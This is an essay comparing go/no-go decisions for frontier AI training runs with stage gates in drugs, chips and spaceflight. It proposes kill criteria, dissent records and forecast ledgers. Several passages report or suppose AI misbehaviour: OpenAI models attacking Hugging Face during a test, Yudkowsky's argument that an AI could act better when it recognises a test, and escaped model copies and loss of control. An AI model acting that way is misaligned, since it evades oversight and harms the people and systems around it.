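The definition that matters most for spending, whether the model was worth its compute, is also the hardest to apply. In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, the AI critic Gary Marcus called large models from Meta and xAI failed experiments, partly because Meta's model was good but not great. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that by August 2026 xAI's owner, SpaceX, had a new model roughly level with one of OpenAI's best, and Meta's new models were competitive at much lower cost. These later successes don't prove that the earlier runs were worth their price, but if the labs used what they had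 learned from those runs, judging them only by the first models left out part of the return.

A run could crash twice, need a rollback, match its forecast exactly and produce a model that nobody wants. It would count as a failure under all of these definitions except the one based on the forecast.

### Why nobody can count the failures

Rocket launches are hard to hide, and *GCAT* (McDowell, 2025) attempts a complete public list of launch vehicles. Drug companies must register trials conducted in the United States, so Schuhmacher and colleagues could count ingredients that never won approval. AI labs have no comparable register, and they can abandon a run without telling anyone. Even for completed runs, outsiders have to guess how large they were. *Transformer* reports a suggestion that xAI had finished a run of 10²⁷ operations, alongside other estimates closer to 10²⁶.

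Labs also choose which details to publish, and they have more reason to publish the loss curve from a smooth run than from a bad one. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), for example, reports only one loss spike in all of pretraining and describes three kinds of instability that the model's engineers learned to control.

Suppose 10 of 20 training runs succeed, and labs disclose 8 of the successes but only 2 of the failures. The success rate among disclosed runs would be 80%, although the true rate is 50%. Collecting more public reports would not correct the error if labs kept disclosing in the same way.

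A stopped run can also be hard to classify. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks after its models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs remained on hold. Liu's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks* (2026), in Yicai, reported that online commenters worried labs could start using safety pauses to explain away runs that were performing badly. The article gives no evidence that OpenAI did this, but outsiders would find it hard to tell a real safety pause from an excuse for a bad run.

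### How a borrowed rate decides the forecast

Suppose a lab has records of five comparable runs, four of which succeeded, and wants the probability that the next one will succeed. Five runs are too few to settle the matter, so the lab combines them with a prior, an estimate it held before seeing them. A simple way to express a prior is as a number of imaginary earlier runs. If the prior is worth a successes in n runs, and the lab then observes s successes in m runs, the forecast is

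(a + s) ÷ (n + m).

A flat prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, is worth one success in two runs. The forecast is then 5 ÷ 7, or 71%. The table compares it with priors borrowed from other fields:

| Prior | Equivalent record | Forecast after 4 successes in 5 | Forecast after 40 successes in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 in 2 | 71% | 79% |
| Similar to new rockets | 10 in 20 | 56% | 71% |
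| Drugs from Phase I | 8 in 100 | 11% | 32% |
| Drugs from Phase I, with less weight | 0.8 in 10 | 32% | 68% |
| Drugs from Phase III | 58 in 100 | 59% | 65% |

If a run costs 100 and a success is worth 150, the lab needs at least a 67% chance of success to break even. With only five runs on record, the lab should start the run under the flat prior but not under any of the others. The evidence is the same in every case, so the decision changes only because of the borrowed rate.

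Using the drug success rate as a prior for training runs requires choosing how much weight to give it. If the drug record counts as 100 earlier training runs, then even after 40 successes in 50 actual runs, the forecast chance of success would be only 32%. BIO's drug rate is precise because it covers thousands of programmes, but that doesn't make it relevant to AI. Someone who doubts the comparison should give it the weight of a few runs, or none.

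Observed runs can also be evidence against a prior. If the true success rate were 8%, a lab would get at least four successes in about one of every 5,000 sets of five runs. A lab with that record should conclude that either the drug rate is wrong for its runs or its records leave out failures, rather than average the two figures.

To justify using another field's failure rate as a forecast, the lab would have to show that both fields define success in the same way, start counting projects at a similar stage, and include projects of similar novelty. None of the three headline rates meets all these conditions.

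### Patterns that carry over better than the numbers

In all three fields, projects can fail late after passing a series of gates, for reasons that also apply to AI. Early tests are imperfect proxies, so some weak candidates pass them. Some faults appear only in the full system or after long operation, like the instability in Marin's 32-billion-parameter model. In *K2-Horizon*'s runs, loss spikes continued late into training, and the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the model's parameters, gave little warning. *K2-V2*'s spikes came mostly in the first 40% of training, so the timing varies. A lab should expect some promising runs to fail late, but it can't use failure rates from drug trials to estimate how many.

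Unfamiliar designs also fail more often than familiar ones. Cross and Vesely estimated that their hypothetical rocket's risk would fall from 13.4% on the first flight to 1.3% after ten flights without a failure. A training run that repeats a proven recipe should likewise be less likely to fail than one that combines a new design with a new scale, though a tenfold difference would be much harder to defend.

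Forecasts built from a list of known risks also tend to be too optimistic. Cross and Vesely found that conventional risk models had underestimated early rocket failures, because they described a mature vehicle and left out many design errors and faults that only a test of the whole system would reveal. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* reports that space shuttle managers believed the chance of losing a crew was about 1 in 100, but a later estimate for the early flights was 1 in 10. If a lab lists ten independent risks of 1% each, the combined risk of just under 10% is a minimum, because it leaves out every fault that nobody listed.

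## Where do the comparisons break down?

Training a frontier model differs from testing a drug, making a chip or launching a rocket in at least seven ways that affect how much evidence a lab needs before it starts. Most of these differences are reasons to start on weaker evidence and rely more on the ability to stop the run.

| Difference | Separates AI training mainly from | Effect on the decision to start |
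|---|---|---|
| A failed run leaves chips and checkpoints | Spaceflight and chips | Accept a lower chance of success |
| Models are better or worse by degrees | Drugs | Estimate the size of the gain as well as the odds |
| Engineers see the loss throughout the run | Chips and drugs | Start sooner, with a plan for stopping |
| Training methods change between runs | Drugs and spaceflight | Give old results less weight |
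| A wasted run injures nobody | Drugs and crewed flights | Tolerate more failed starts |
| Labs generally don't need outside permission | Drugs | Set up an independent review inside the lab |
| Rivals catch up within months | Drugs and spaceflight | Drop slow checks that are unlikely to find anything |

### What a failed run leaves behind

A lab that stops a training run still has its chips, its data and every checkpoint it saved, whereas a rocket that explodes is gone and a flawed mask set may be worthless. The lab can go back to an earlier checkpoint, or train two versions from the same one to see whether a repair works. It can also use the unfinished model's outputs to train a smaller model (distillation). AI Engineer's *Pretraining & midtraining* describes pretraining as producing broadly reusable behaviour that later stages extend, so a disappointing model may still be a useful starting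 point. The lab mainly loses time and the other work its chips could have done.

How much work a checkpoint saves depends on when the fault began. If engineers discover a fault on day 70 of a run and it began on day 60, they can go back to day 60 and lose 10 days. If the fault was in the code from the first day, as in the earlier example of a leak from later words, every checkpoint contains it and they lose all 70. Finding the fault sooner would reduce that loss, but saving checkpoints more often would not.

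Salvage value lowers the chance of success that a lab needs. If a run costs C, a success is worth V, and the lab can recover a share r of the cost after a failure, the run is worth starting when the probability of success is at least

(1 − r)C ÷ (V − rC).

In the earlier example, with a cost of 100 and a success worth 150, the threshold was 67%. It falls to 58% if the lab can recover 30% of the cost after a failure, and to 44% if it can recover 60%. The threshold is also 44% if the lab can always recognise a failing run after spending 40% of the budget, because it can then stop and save the other 60%.

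These recovery rates are hypothetical, and a lab could easily overestimate its own. Chips freed by stopping a run are useful only if another worthwhile job is ready for them. The difference from the other fields is one of degree, since chip designers can repair some faults with spare cells and SpaceX learns from the Starships it loses.

### Success by degrees

The FDA either approves a drug or does not, but a new model may be slightly better than the last one, or better at some things and worse at others. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on the company's index of general ability, one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon. Neon also cost 17% less per task and finished in about 21 minutes instead of 36. On a test of working with documents, Neon scored 33.4% at its second-highest effort setting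 but 28.0% at the highest. Whether training Neon was a success depends on which of these results Google cared about.

Graded outcomes can make a risky run more attractive, because a lab that gets a worse model can keep using the old one. If a run's gain over the old model follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its average value to the lab is

μ × Φ(μ ÷ σ) + σ × φ(μ ÷ σ),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point and φ is the curve's height there. A safe run with an average gain of 4 points and a standard deviation of 4 is worth 4.33 points. A risky run with an average gain of only 2 points but a standard deviation of 8 is worth 4.29, almost the same. This assumes that every extra point is equally valuable and that the old model remains competitive while the new one trains.

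Labs sometimes turn a graded result back into a yes-or-no decision. Google had expected to release its large Gemini 3.5 Pro model in June 2026. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded internal candidates for the model because they did not improve enough on Flash, its line of smaller and cheaper models. A large model can therefore be rejected because one of the company's small models is already good enough. To predict this, a lab would have to forecast both the large model's score and how good its small models would be by then.

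### What engineers can see during a run

An AI lab sees the training loss at every step, whereas a drug sponsor normally does not see a trial's results by treatment group until the end, and a chip designer waits months after tape-out for the first chips. The lab can therefore start a run on weaker evidence, provided it has set its stopping rules in advance and is prepared to act on what it sees.

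This advantage applies mainly to pretraining. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after that stage, but it misses later gains. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives the figures for several OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
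| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

According to oaoage, a lab can also shift the loss figure by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss with their own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of their curves but not the values. As the later stages of training grow, labs must rely more on task scores and so face more false alarms.

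### How quickly old evidence goes out of date

Training methods change from one project to the next, unlike human biology and the laws of physics. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A lab that had tuned a gate on earlier runs would have learned little from it about the new methods.

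A lab can allow for this by giving older runs less weight. If it does one large run every six months and a result loses half its relevance each year, its last five runs have weights of 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25. Together they count as 2.8 current runs. If the lab gave all five full weight, it would be too confident in its forecast of the next run.

The other fields change too. Chipmakers move to a new generation of manufacturing every few years, and drug companies have moved to harder diseases. Some evidence about training lasts, since a number format that cannot represent 2,049 will have the same limit next year. A lab should discount its record of which recipes worked more heavily than its record of hardware and software faults.

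### Who bears the cost of a mistake

Strict error limits in drug trials protect people, because a regulator that approves a useless drug exposes patients to side effects and may keep them from a better treatment. A space agency that launches too early can kill its crew. By contrast, a lab whose training run produces a poor model wastes its own money and chip time.

The lab can therefore accept a failure rate that would be indefensible for a crewed flight. In the example above with no salvage, it should start any run with better than a 67% chance of success, even though up to a third of such runs will fail. The lab also has no patients to protect from an inferior treatment, so it can let a doubtful run continue for another week to learn more. The extra week is worthwhile if the information is worth more than what the chips would otherwise have produced.

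All this applies only to wasted compute. A finished model can also harm people who had no say in the decision to train it.

### Does anyone have to give permission?

A drug company cannot begin human trials if FDA orders a clinical hold. The two best-known Western laws on frontier AI, as they stood at the start of 2026, gave no authority a similar power over the start of a training run and did not require developers to wait for approval. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations in training. For models above 10²⁶ operations, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and all developers of such models to report serious incidents. Such rules change quickly, so a lab would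 need to check them again before each run.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on frontier AI are largely based on the assumption that more capable models come from more pretraining. Anthropic later disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer operations than California's threshold, which supports the concern. backslashN argues that this is also a problem for proposed international agreements that would depend on monitoring large computing clusters.

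The limits that labs were discussing in late 2026 were voluntary. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that labs individually adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, each promising not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. Their stated tasks are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how the company divides its compute. They would be observers without the power to refuse a run.

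Chip designers don't need a regulator's approval for a tape-out either, so this difference is mainly between AI and medicine. Nobody outside the lab will stop a badly planned run or agree beforehand, as the FDA does before Phase III, on what evidence should count. If the lab wants either safeguard, it has to give someone inside the company the independence to provide it.

### The price of delay

Extra checks take time, and lost time matters more in AI than in most other fields. If a new model leads the market for three months before a rival passes it, a month's delay removes a third of that lead. The same delay removes less than 1% of the selling time of a drug that sells for ten years before cheap copies arrive.

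Google's delay in releasing Gemini 3.5 Pro shows how such a delay can harm a company. By July 2026 the model was late, and The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race* reported that coding tools from OpenAI and Anthropic were drawing developers away. Financial analysts questioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about it. In early September, Shao reported that Google's best model ranked tenth on Artificial Analysis's index and that Meta's AI chief was mocking the company online. Google recovered its position within eleven weeks, with Neon ranking third by 18 November, although the ranking doesn't show how many developers came back.

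Competition is a reason to drop weak checks, but it strengthens the case for checks that prevent long delays. A two-week check saves time on average if it has more than a one-in-six chance of catching a fault that would waste 12 weeks. A lab that skips such a check because its rivals are close will probably fall further behind.

### Is there still one giant run?

The comparisons so far mostly assume that a lab stakes a large share of its resources on one rare run. Google's 2026 releases only partly fit this assumption. In July, Google announced on its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) that it had begun its "most ambitious pre-training run yet", for Gemini 4. According to 9to5Google (2026), Pichai said that the next generation would need "much larger base models", but also that Google was aiming to release models almost monthly.

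Neon, released in November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Constantin's *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (2026) reported that Neon replaced Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier model in the same family, in the Gemini app. Seven weeks is too short for four large pretraining runs in succession, so the models probably share a pretrained base or come from parallel runs. Other labs also produce models quickly. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, describes three unreleased Anthropic models dated August, September and November.

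The decision to start is often several decisions of different sizes. A lab commits to a large base model occasionally and to smaller rounds of later training much more often. Shao reports that Flash models take less compute to modify, so several teams at Google can try different approaches in parallel, while changes to the larger Pro models need more resources. A long review makes sense for the base model, but a lab that runs later rounds every month could not spend a month reviewing each one first.

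Building several models on one base spreads its cost, much as a set of masks is cheaper per chip when the company makes more chips. If the base costs 400 and leads to four useful models, each accounts for 100. But the models also share the base's faults. If the base has a 10% chance of a serious hidden fault, there is a 10% chance that all four models have it. If the lab had trained each model from scratch with the same independent risk, the chance that all four were faulty would be 1 in 10,000. The average number of faulty models is 0.4 in both cases, but with a shared base either all four have the fault or none do. Frequent releases can therefore make the base model a more important commitment, even if each release seems like a small step.

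Training after pretraining can also grow large enough to need its own strict review. The reinforcement learning runs that OpenAI kept on hold in August 2026 were the largest it had planned. A lab that strictly reviewed only pretraining would let such a run start without that review.

### Do the comparisons understate the danger?

The differences so far mostly suggest that labs can reasonably take more risks than drug companies or space agencies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues nearly the opposite about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) starts with space probes, because engineers cannot reach them after launch.

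NASA's Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its designers had expected faults and made it able to receive new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky uses this case to argue that being able to send repairs does not make a probe accessible, because a fault can disable the repair system itself.

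NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes, had test chambers and understood the physics very well, but no ground test had reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in weightlessness.

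Yudkowsky applies both lessons to AI. Developers can safely experiment only on systems too weak to overpower humanity, so any method of controlling a stronger system has to work the first time it matters. The change in conditions may also affect how the AI behaves. Lending someone ten dollars is a poor test of whether to trust them with a billion, because they can work out when stealing is worthwhile. An AI might likewise recognize a test and behave better during it, which a valve on a test stand cannot do.

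Rockets and AI models often fail and engineers improve them, as SpaceX does with Starship. Yudkowsky responds to this objection by accepting that people learn from earlier systems but denying that they will learn enough. A project can allow many attempts at its parts but only one attempt overall. For example, a shoe company can redesign its shoe repeatedly, but it usually gets only one chance to succeed before the money runs out. Lessons from earlier probes helped Mars Observer, but NASA still lost it.

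The disagreement is about how much carries over from weaker systems to stronger ones. In the discussion below the essay, one critic accepts that there will be attempts where failure is irrecoverable, but expects work with weaker AIs to change the odds substantially. How much it helps would depend on how much time is available, how well people use that time and how similar the systems are. The critic complains that Yudkowsky seldom addresses the best reasons for expecting such work to be useful. Another commenter gives an example in which gradual progress doesn't protect people. If they fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a safe test at a tenth of the power does not show that the full bomb is safe. Small steps help only if the early ones would reveal the problem, which is also the test of a good proxy in drug research.

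The historical cases can't show how likely failure is, because Yudkowsky chose them to illustrate failure. Viking 1 had already landed successfully and worked for years before the faulty update. Projects with only one chance sometimes succeed, and their odds depend on how difficult and unfamiliar the work is.

A commenter from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, separates these questions by asking how new an attempt is and how bad its failure would be. Realistic tests beforehand make the attempt less new. Monitoring and other safeguards can make a failure survivable. The commenter expects several dangerous attempts, since each generation of AI will help build the next. If two attempts each have an independent one-in-three chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is

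1 − (2/3)² = 56%.

The same commenter puts the overall chance of failure at about 80 or 90% if companies keep racing. These figures are personal judgments, not measured rates, but they show why a small risk at each step could be unacceptable if the steps continue.

### Wasted compute and lost control

Yudkowsky's argument and the case for relaxed gates can both be right, because the first is about the harm a model might do and the second is about what a run might waste. A checkpoint restores a model's earlier state, but it cannot retrieve an escaped copy or undo an attack. The salvage value in the formula above therefore applies only to losses from a wasted run.

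The two losses can also differ greatly in size. If a run had a 20% chance of wasting $300 million and a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing a model that causes $10 trillion of damage, the expected waste would be $60 million and the expected damage would be $1 billion. Making the run cheaper would hardly change the expected damage. Both probabilities are hypothetical, and no sum of money adequately represents human extinction.

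A lab whose only stopping rule is meant to prevent waste will stop a run when the model does worse than forecast, but would treat an unexpected leap in ability as good news and carry on. To avoid losing control, the lab should also pause a run when the model does much better than forecast, because its abilities may have outgrown the safeguards.

Pachocki's proposed limits are the second kind of rule, but measuring loss alone is not enough. A lab that had reached its limit could still make the model more capable through reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage this, although reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. Labs could also use the wait to find better ways to train.

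The safety decision also can't always wait until release. A model may already run code and use tools during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. The danger depends on the model's abilities and the systems it can access, so a lab needs to consider both before each stage that expands either, even if that stage uses little compute.

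## Which practices could a lab adopt?

An AI lab could adopt several practices from drug companies, chip designers and space agencies without waiting for a regulator. It could decide which results would cancel a run before seeing any, give the decision to someone other than the project's champion, and rehearse the whole run on the real cluster. It could also limit untested changes, record dissent and waivers, and compare its forecasts with what happened. No strong evidence shows that these practices work in AI, and even the drug industry's evidence for its own reforms is mixed. But most would cost little compared with a frontier training run.

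### How labs say they decide now

Labs publish little about who approves a training run. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, calls the structure of their training teams "a closely guarded secret". Some of the most detailed accounts come from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Chen said that every one to two months he and Jakub Pachocki rank about 300 projects in a spreadsheet and allocate compute among them. He said that more compute goes to exploration than to training the final model, and that people try to make "backroom deals" for chips.

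By June 2026, OpenAI was concentrating on fewer projects. In Latent Space's *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), Chen described three to five large bets in each part of the research organisation. Managers also get flexible pools of compute for ideas they believe in. This is closer to a portfolio review than to a stage gate. Projects compete for the same chips, as they should, but Chen did not mention a result that would stop a particular run.

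In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic explained why labs hold back from large commitments. He compared such a commitment to a space mission that arrives sooner if it waits for a faster ship. He said that reinforcement learning lets a lab add abilities step by step, but that a team that finds a mistake halfway through pretraining has "really messed it up".

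OpenAI began preparing for GPT-4.5 about a year before training. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5* quotes the team as saying it did "a number of very large de-risking runs". The team also studied whether the benefit of each new feature persisted at larger sizes, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, which is notes on the same discussion. OpenAI still started the run with many unresolved issues, because fixing them all first would have delayed it unreasonably.

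A single "go" decision may also no longer suit how some labs train models. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Executive Explains the Insatiable Appetite For AI Chips* that the head of OpenAI's data-centre team described its models as essentially always in training. A lab that works this way could place a gate before each fixed increment of compute spending, such as every additional $50 million.

### Kill criteria written before the results

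A lab could adopt a rule for pausing or stopping a training run, similar to the futility rules in clinical trials and the launch criteria for rockets. The rule might require the team to pause the run if the loss is more than 0.04 nats above forecast at the quarter or halfway point, and to stop it if they can't find and fix the cause within five days. Writing the rule takes a few days of argument, but the larger drawback is that it will sometimes stop a good run.

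The strongest objection to cancellation criteria is the risk of false alarms. A member of the GPT-4.5 team said that when something looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time. Early in that run, the team's status tracker showed as much as two years to completion, until engineers fixed several problems and training sped up. A rule against any run projected to last more than a year would have ended it, though it is debatable whether that would have been a mistake, given how observers received GPT-4.5. A sensible criterion therefore requires the lab to pause the run and search for the cause first, and to cancel only if the search fails.

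### A decision-maker who is not the champion

Lilly's Chorus unit and NASA's use of separately funded safety specialists both gave a project's judges some independence from it. A lab could give the decision to a senior person who controls compute but did not propose the run and gains nothing if it goes ahead. That person would need perhaps a week to understand the evidence, and a few engineers from other teams to check it.

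However, an impartial judge may reject the best unusual ideas. Chen recalled that OpenAI's bet on reasoning models was very unpopular at first because pretraining was already working. He said it depended on the conviction of people like Pachocki. A lab can reduce this risk by letting champions draw on the flexible pools for early experiments and bringing in the independent judge only for the large commitment.

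Seniority alone does not make someone independent. Lambert warns that leaders sometimes order a team to follow a technical decision that its experiments do not support. Senior managers can also have their own priorities. Several sources told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected requests for extra compute from its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI.

The same separation is useful for the tests. Chen favours having one team write evaluations and another optimise the models, so that the first team has a reason to make its tests hard.

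### A short rehearsal on the real cluster

Before Artemis II, NASA fuelled the rocket and practised the countdown. A lab could likewise run its final configuration for two days on every chip it plans to use, with the real data and software. During the rehearsal, engineers would switch off some machines and restart the run from a checkpoint.

A two-day rehearsal is about 2% of a 90-day run. If the team finds nothing wrong, it can continue from the rehearsal's last checkpoint and lose almost none of that work. But other projects have to wait for the chips. Stanford's *Scaling Run Completed* describes a smaller case, a 64-hour tuning run on up to 192 chips in July 2026, ahead of a larger research project. The run used at most 12,300 chip-hours, but ordinary batch jobs on the cluster had to wait from Friday afternoon until Monday morning.

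A rehearsal can catch frequent faults but is likely to miss those that take many steps to appear. GPT-4.5 had a bug that crashed training once every hundred or thousand steps. If a fault occurs at random once every 1,000 steps on average, a rehearsal of 3,000 steps has a 95% chance of revealing it. If it occurs once every 70,000 steps, the chance is 4%. Such a rehearsal would probably have missed the instability in Marin's 32-billion-parameter model, which appeared at around 70,000 steps.

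### A limit on untested changes

A lab could limit each run to, say, eight changes that it has not already used together in a fairly large model. Chip designers reuse proven blocks, and NASA's advisers worried about flights that tried too many new things. The limit would also give managers an impersonal reason to refuse weak additions. Lambert lists forcing individual teammates' contributions into the final model as one way projects fail.

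A strict limit on the number of changes per run would delay progress. If 20 changes each make training 3% more efficient and the gains multiply, using all of them makes it 81% more efficient, while using ten makes it 34% more efficient. The other ten may then wait months for the next big run. The best argument against a strict limit is that a competitor that risks using all 20 at once and succeeds will be ahead. Lambert describes managing such "yolo runs" well as a coveted skill.

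Teams can also evade the limit by describing five changes as one, so a reviewer would have to count the settings and pieces of code that differ from the last successful run rather than the changes the team lists.

### A record of dissent and waivers

NASA has a formal route for dissent, and chip teams keep lists of the checks they have waived. A lab could combine the two in one document that anyone on the project can add to. Each entry would state the concern, the evidence, who decided to proceed and why. A waiver would also have an owner and an expiry date, so that someone has to review it again after the run has changed.

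A minority may be right about a technical fault. When the GPT-4.5 team voted on the likely cause of several strange symptoms, the option with the fewest votes was correct. The cause was a bug in a summation function in PyTorch, the open-source software used for training, and fixing it removed symptoms that had seemed unrelated.

Keeping a record of objections takes only hours, but the record can fill up with trivial worries from people who want protection if something goes wrong. A serious objection may then go unread in a long list. Limiting each person to, for example, three objections would help. A manager can also ignore the record, so a dissenter needs someone more senior to appeal to.

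### A ledger of forecasts and outcomes

Drug researchers have the concept of predictive validity but rarely have the data to measure it. An AI lab could collect such data by recording, at each gate, what the team expects from a candidate and how certain it is, then adding the outcome later to the same ledger.

Marin has already published entries of this kind. After its accurate forecast for the 25-billion-parameter model, it made another for a model with 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team predicted a loss of 2.252 before launch and that the run achieved a lower loss. Although this is a good result for the model, a ledger should still count the difference as a forecasting error, because teams will learn to forecast badly if managers reward them for beating forecasts.

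Suppose a lab has tested eight changes on small models, forecast how many points each would add to a coding score in a larger model, and then trained the larger models:

| Change | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast gain | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Actual gain | 7 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | −2 |

The average forecast is 7 points and the average result is 4. To find the correlation, the lab takes each change's distance from both averages, multiplies the two distances and adds up the products, which gives 63. The squared distances add up to 78 for the forecasts and 88 for the results, so the predictive validity is

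63 ÷ √(78 × 88) = 0.76.

The ledger also shows that the forecasts are 3 points too high on average. The correlation would not reveal this, because lowering every forecast by 3 points would not change it. After the lab subtracts 3 points from each forecast, the errors have a standard deviation of about 2.4.

With only eight changes, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.95. With 50 changes and the same result, the range would narrow to between 0.6 and 0.86. A lab can collect 50 entries in a few months at its small-scale gates, but collecting 50 from frontier runs would take so long that the early ones would describe obsolete methods. This is the ledger's main weakness. The lab also has to define the outcome in advance. OpenAI's team recalled that people liked GPT-4.5 much more than it had expected, while many observers called the model a disappointment.

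### Running some of the rejects

An ordinary ledger has outcomes only for the candidates that passed. It therefore cannot show which candidates were wrongly stopped, and it understates the correlation, as happens with animal tests.

A lab could estimate how many good ideas its gate rejects by advancing a few of the rejects anyway. Suppose a gate tests 100 ideas on small models and passes 20 of them to medium-sized runs. Of the 80 rejects, 20 were near misses. The lab randomly picks 5 of the near misses and 3 of the other 60, and gives those medium-sized runs too. If two of the five near misses turn out to be good and none of the other three do, the lab estimates that the gate made about eight false stops, since it ran only one in four of the near misses.

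Eight is a rough estimate, and the lab would need to repeat the exercise several times before changing the gate. It has to choose the rejected ideas at random. Managers with flexible pools may also revive rejected ideas, but they choose the ones they find promising, so their success rate is weak evidence of how the other rejected ideas would do.

The eight extra runs increase the compute used at this stage by 40%. If medium-sized runs take 5% of the lab's research compute, the extra runs take another 2%. People will object to using chips on ideas that have just failed a test, particularly when their own projects are waiting. That objection is decisive for frontier-scale runs, where such checks take too much compute.

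### A worked go/no-go sheet

A hypothetical lab wants to start a 90-day pretraining run that would use $300 million of chip time. It will count the run as a success if the new model, after a standard round of further training, scores at least 2 points higher than its current model on a coding test. The lab values a success at $500 million and expects to recover $60 million of chip time if the run fails. It needs a 55% chance of success to break even, by the earlier formula for salvage value.

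The team proposes a recipe with 14 untested changes. The reviewer asks for a second version with the six riskiest removed.

| | 14 untested changes | 8 untested changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of changes | 91 | 28 |
| Chance of no serious conflict, at 0.4% per pair | 69% | 89% |
| Chance of avoiding other serious faults, after a two-day rehearsal | 95% | 95% |
| Forecast gain from small models | 7 points | 6.5 points |
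| Gain after subtracting the ledger's 3 points | 4 points | 3.5 points |
| Chance of gaining at least 2 points if training goes well | 80% | 73% |
| Overall chance of success | 53% | 62% |
| Expected profit | −$8 million | $35 million |

The overall chance is the product of the three chances above it. For the first recipe, that is 0.69 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 53%, which is just under the threshold, so the verdict is "recycle". The team removes the six changes and rehearses again, which costs $10 million including the delay. The second rehearsal goes well, and the reviewer approves the smaller recipe, which has an expected profit of about $25 million.

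The sheet also records the conditions. The team will review the loss after 25% and 50% of the run and apply the kill criterion described above. It will also pause the run if the loss is much lower than forecast, which could mean a leak in the data or an unexpected jump in ability. One waiver allows slow recovery from checkpoints until day 10. One engineer objects that the learning rate is too high, and the reviewer writes down why the rehearsal seems to resolve the concern.

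The verdict depends heavily on how accurate the forecast is. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* reports a new method that predicted scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 2.04 percentage points, compared with 3.29 for a standard curve. If the errors follow a bell curve, these averages correspond to standard deviations of about 2.6 and 4.1. If the invented lab's errors had a standard deviation of 4.1 instead of 2.4, even the smaller recipe would have only a 55% chance of success. It would break even before the second rehearsal and lose $10 million after it. The same could happen if errors are larger at the frontier than on the medium-sized models where they were measured, so the reviewer should treat a $25 million profit on a $300 million run as a narrow pass.

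### Should AI models need approval, like drugs?

Some people want a gate outside the lab. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on the FDA's methods to propose oversight of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. The proposal's closest precedent was the FDA's regime for high-risk medical devices, according to Digital Watch's *Ada Lovelace institute publishes new report on applying FDA oversight Lessons*.

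The idea came up again in October 2026, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style system for AI (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). Hinton said that convincing the FDA to approve a drug takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and that AI should face at least that kind of requirement (凤凰网, *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026). OpenAI had recently held back its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow instructions and stay within its permissions.

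A drug trial can measure whether a drug works for its stated use. A foundation model can be used for almost any text task, so nobody can list all its possible harms in advance. For this reason, the AI Now Institute (2024) argued that the FDA's approach suits specific applications better than the models underneath them, for which financial risk regulation may be a better guide. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that evaluations alone cannot establish that a product built on such a model is safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*.

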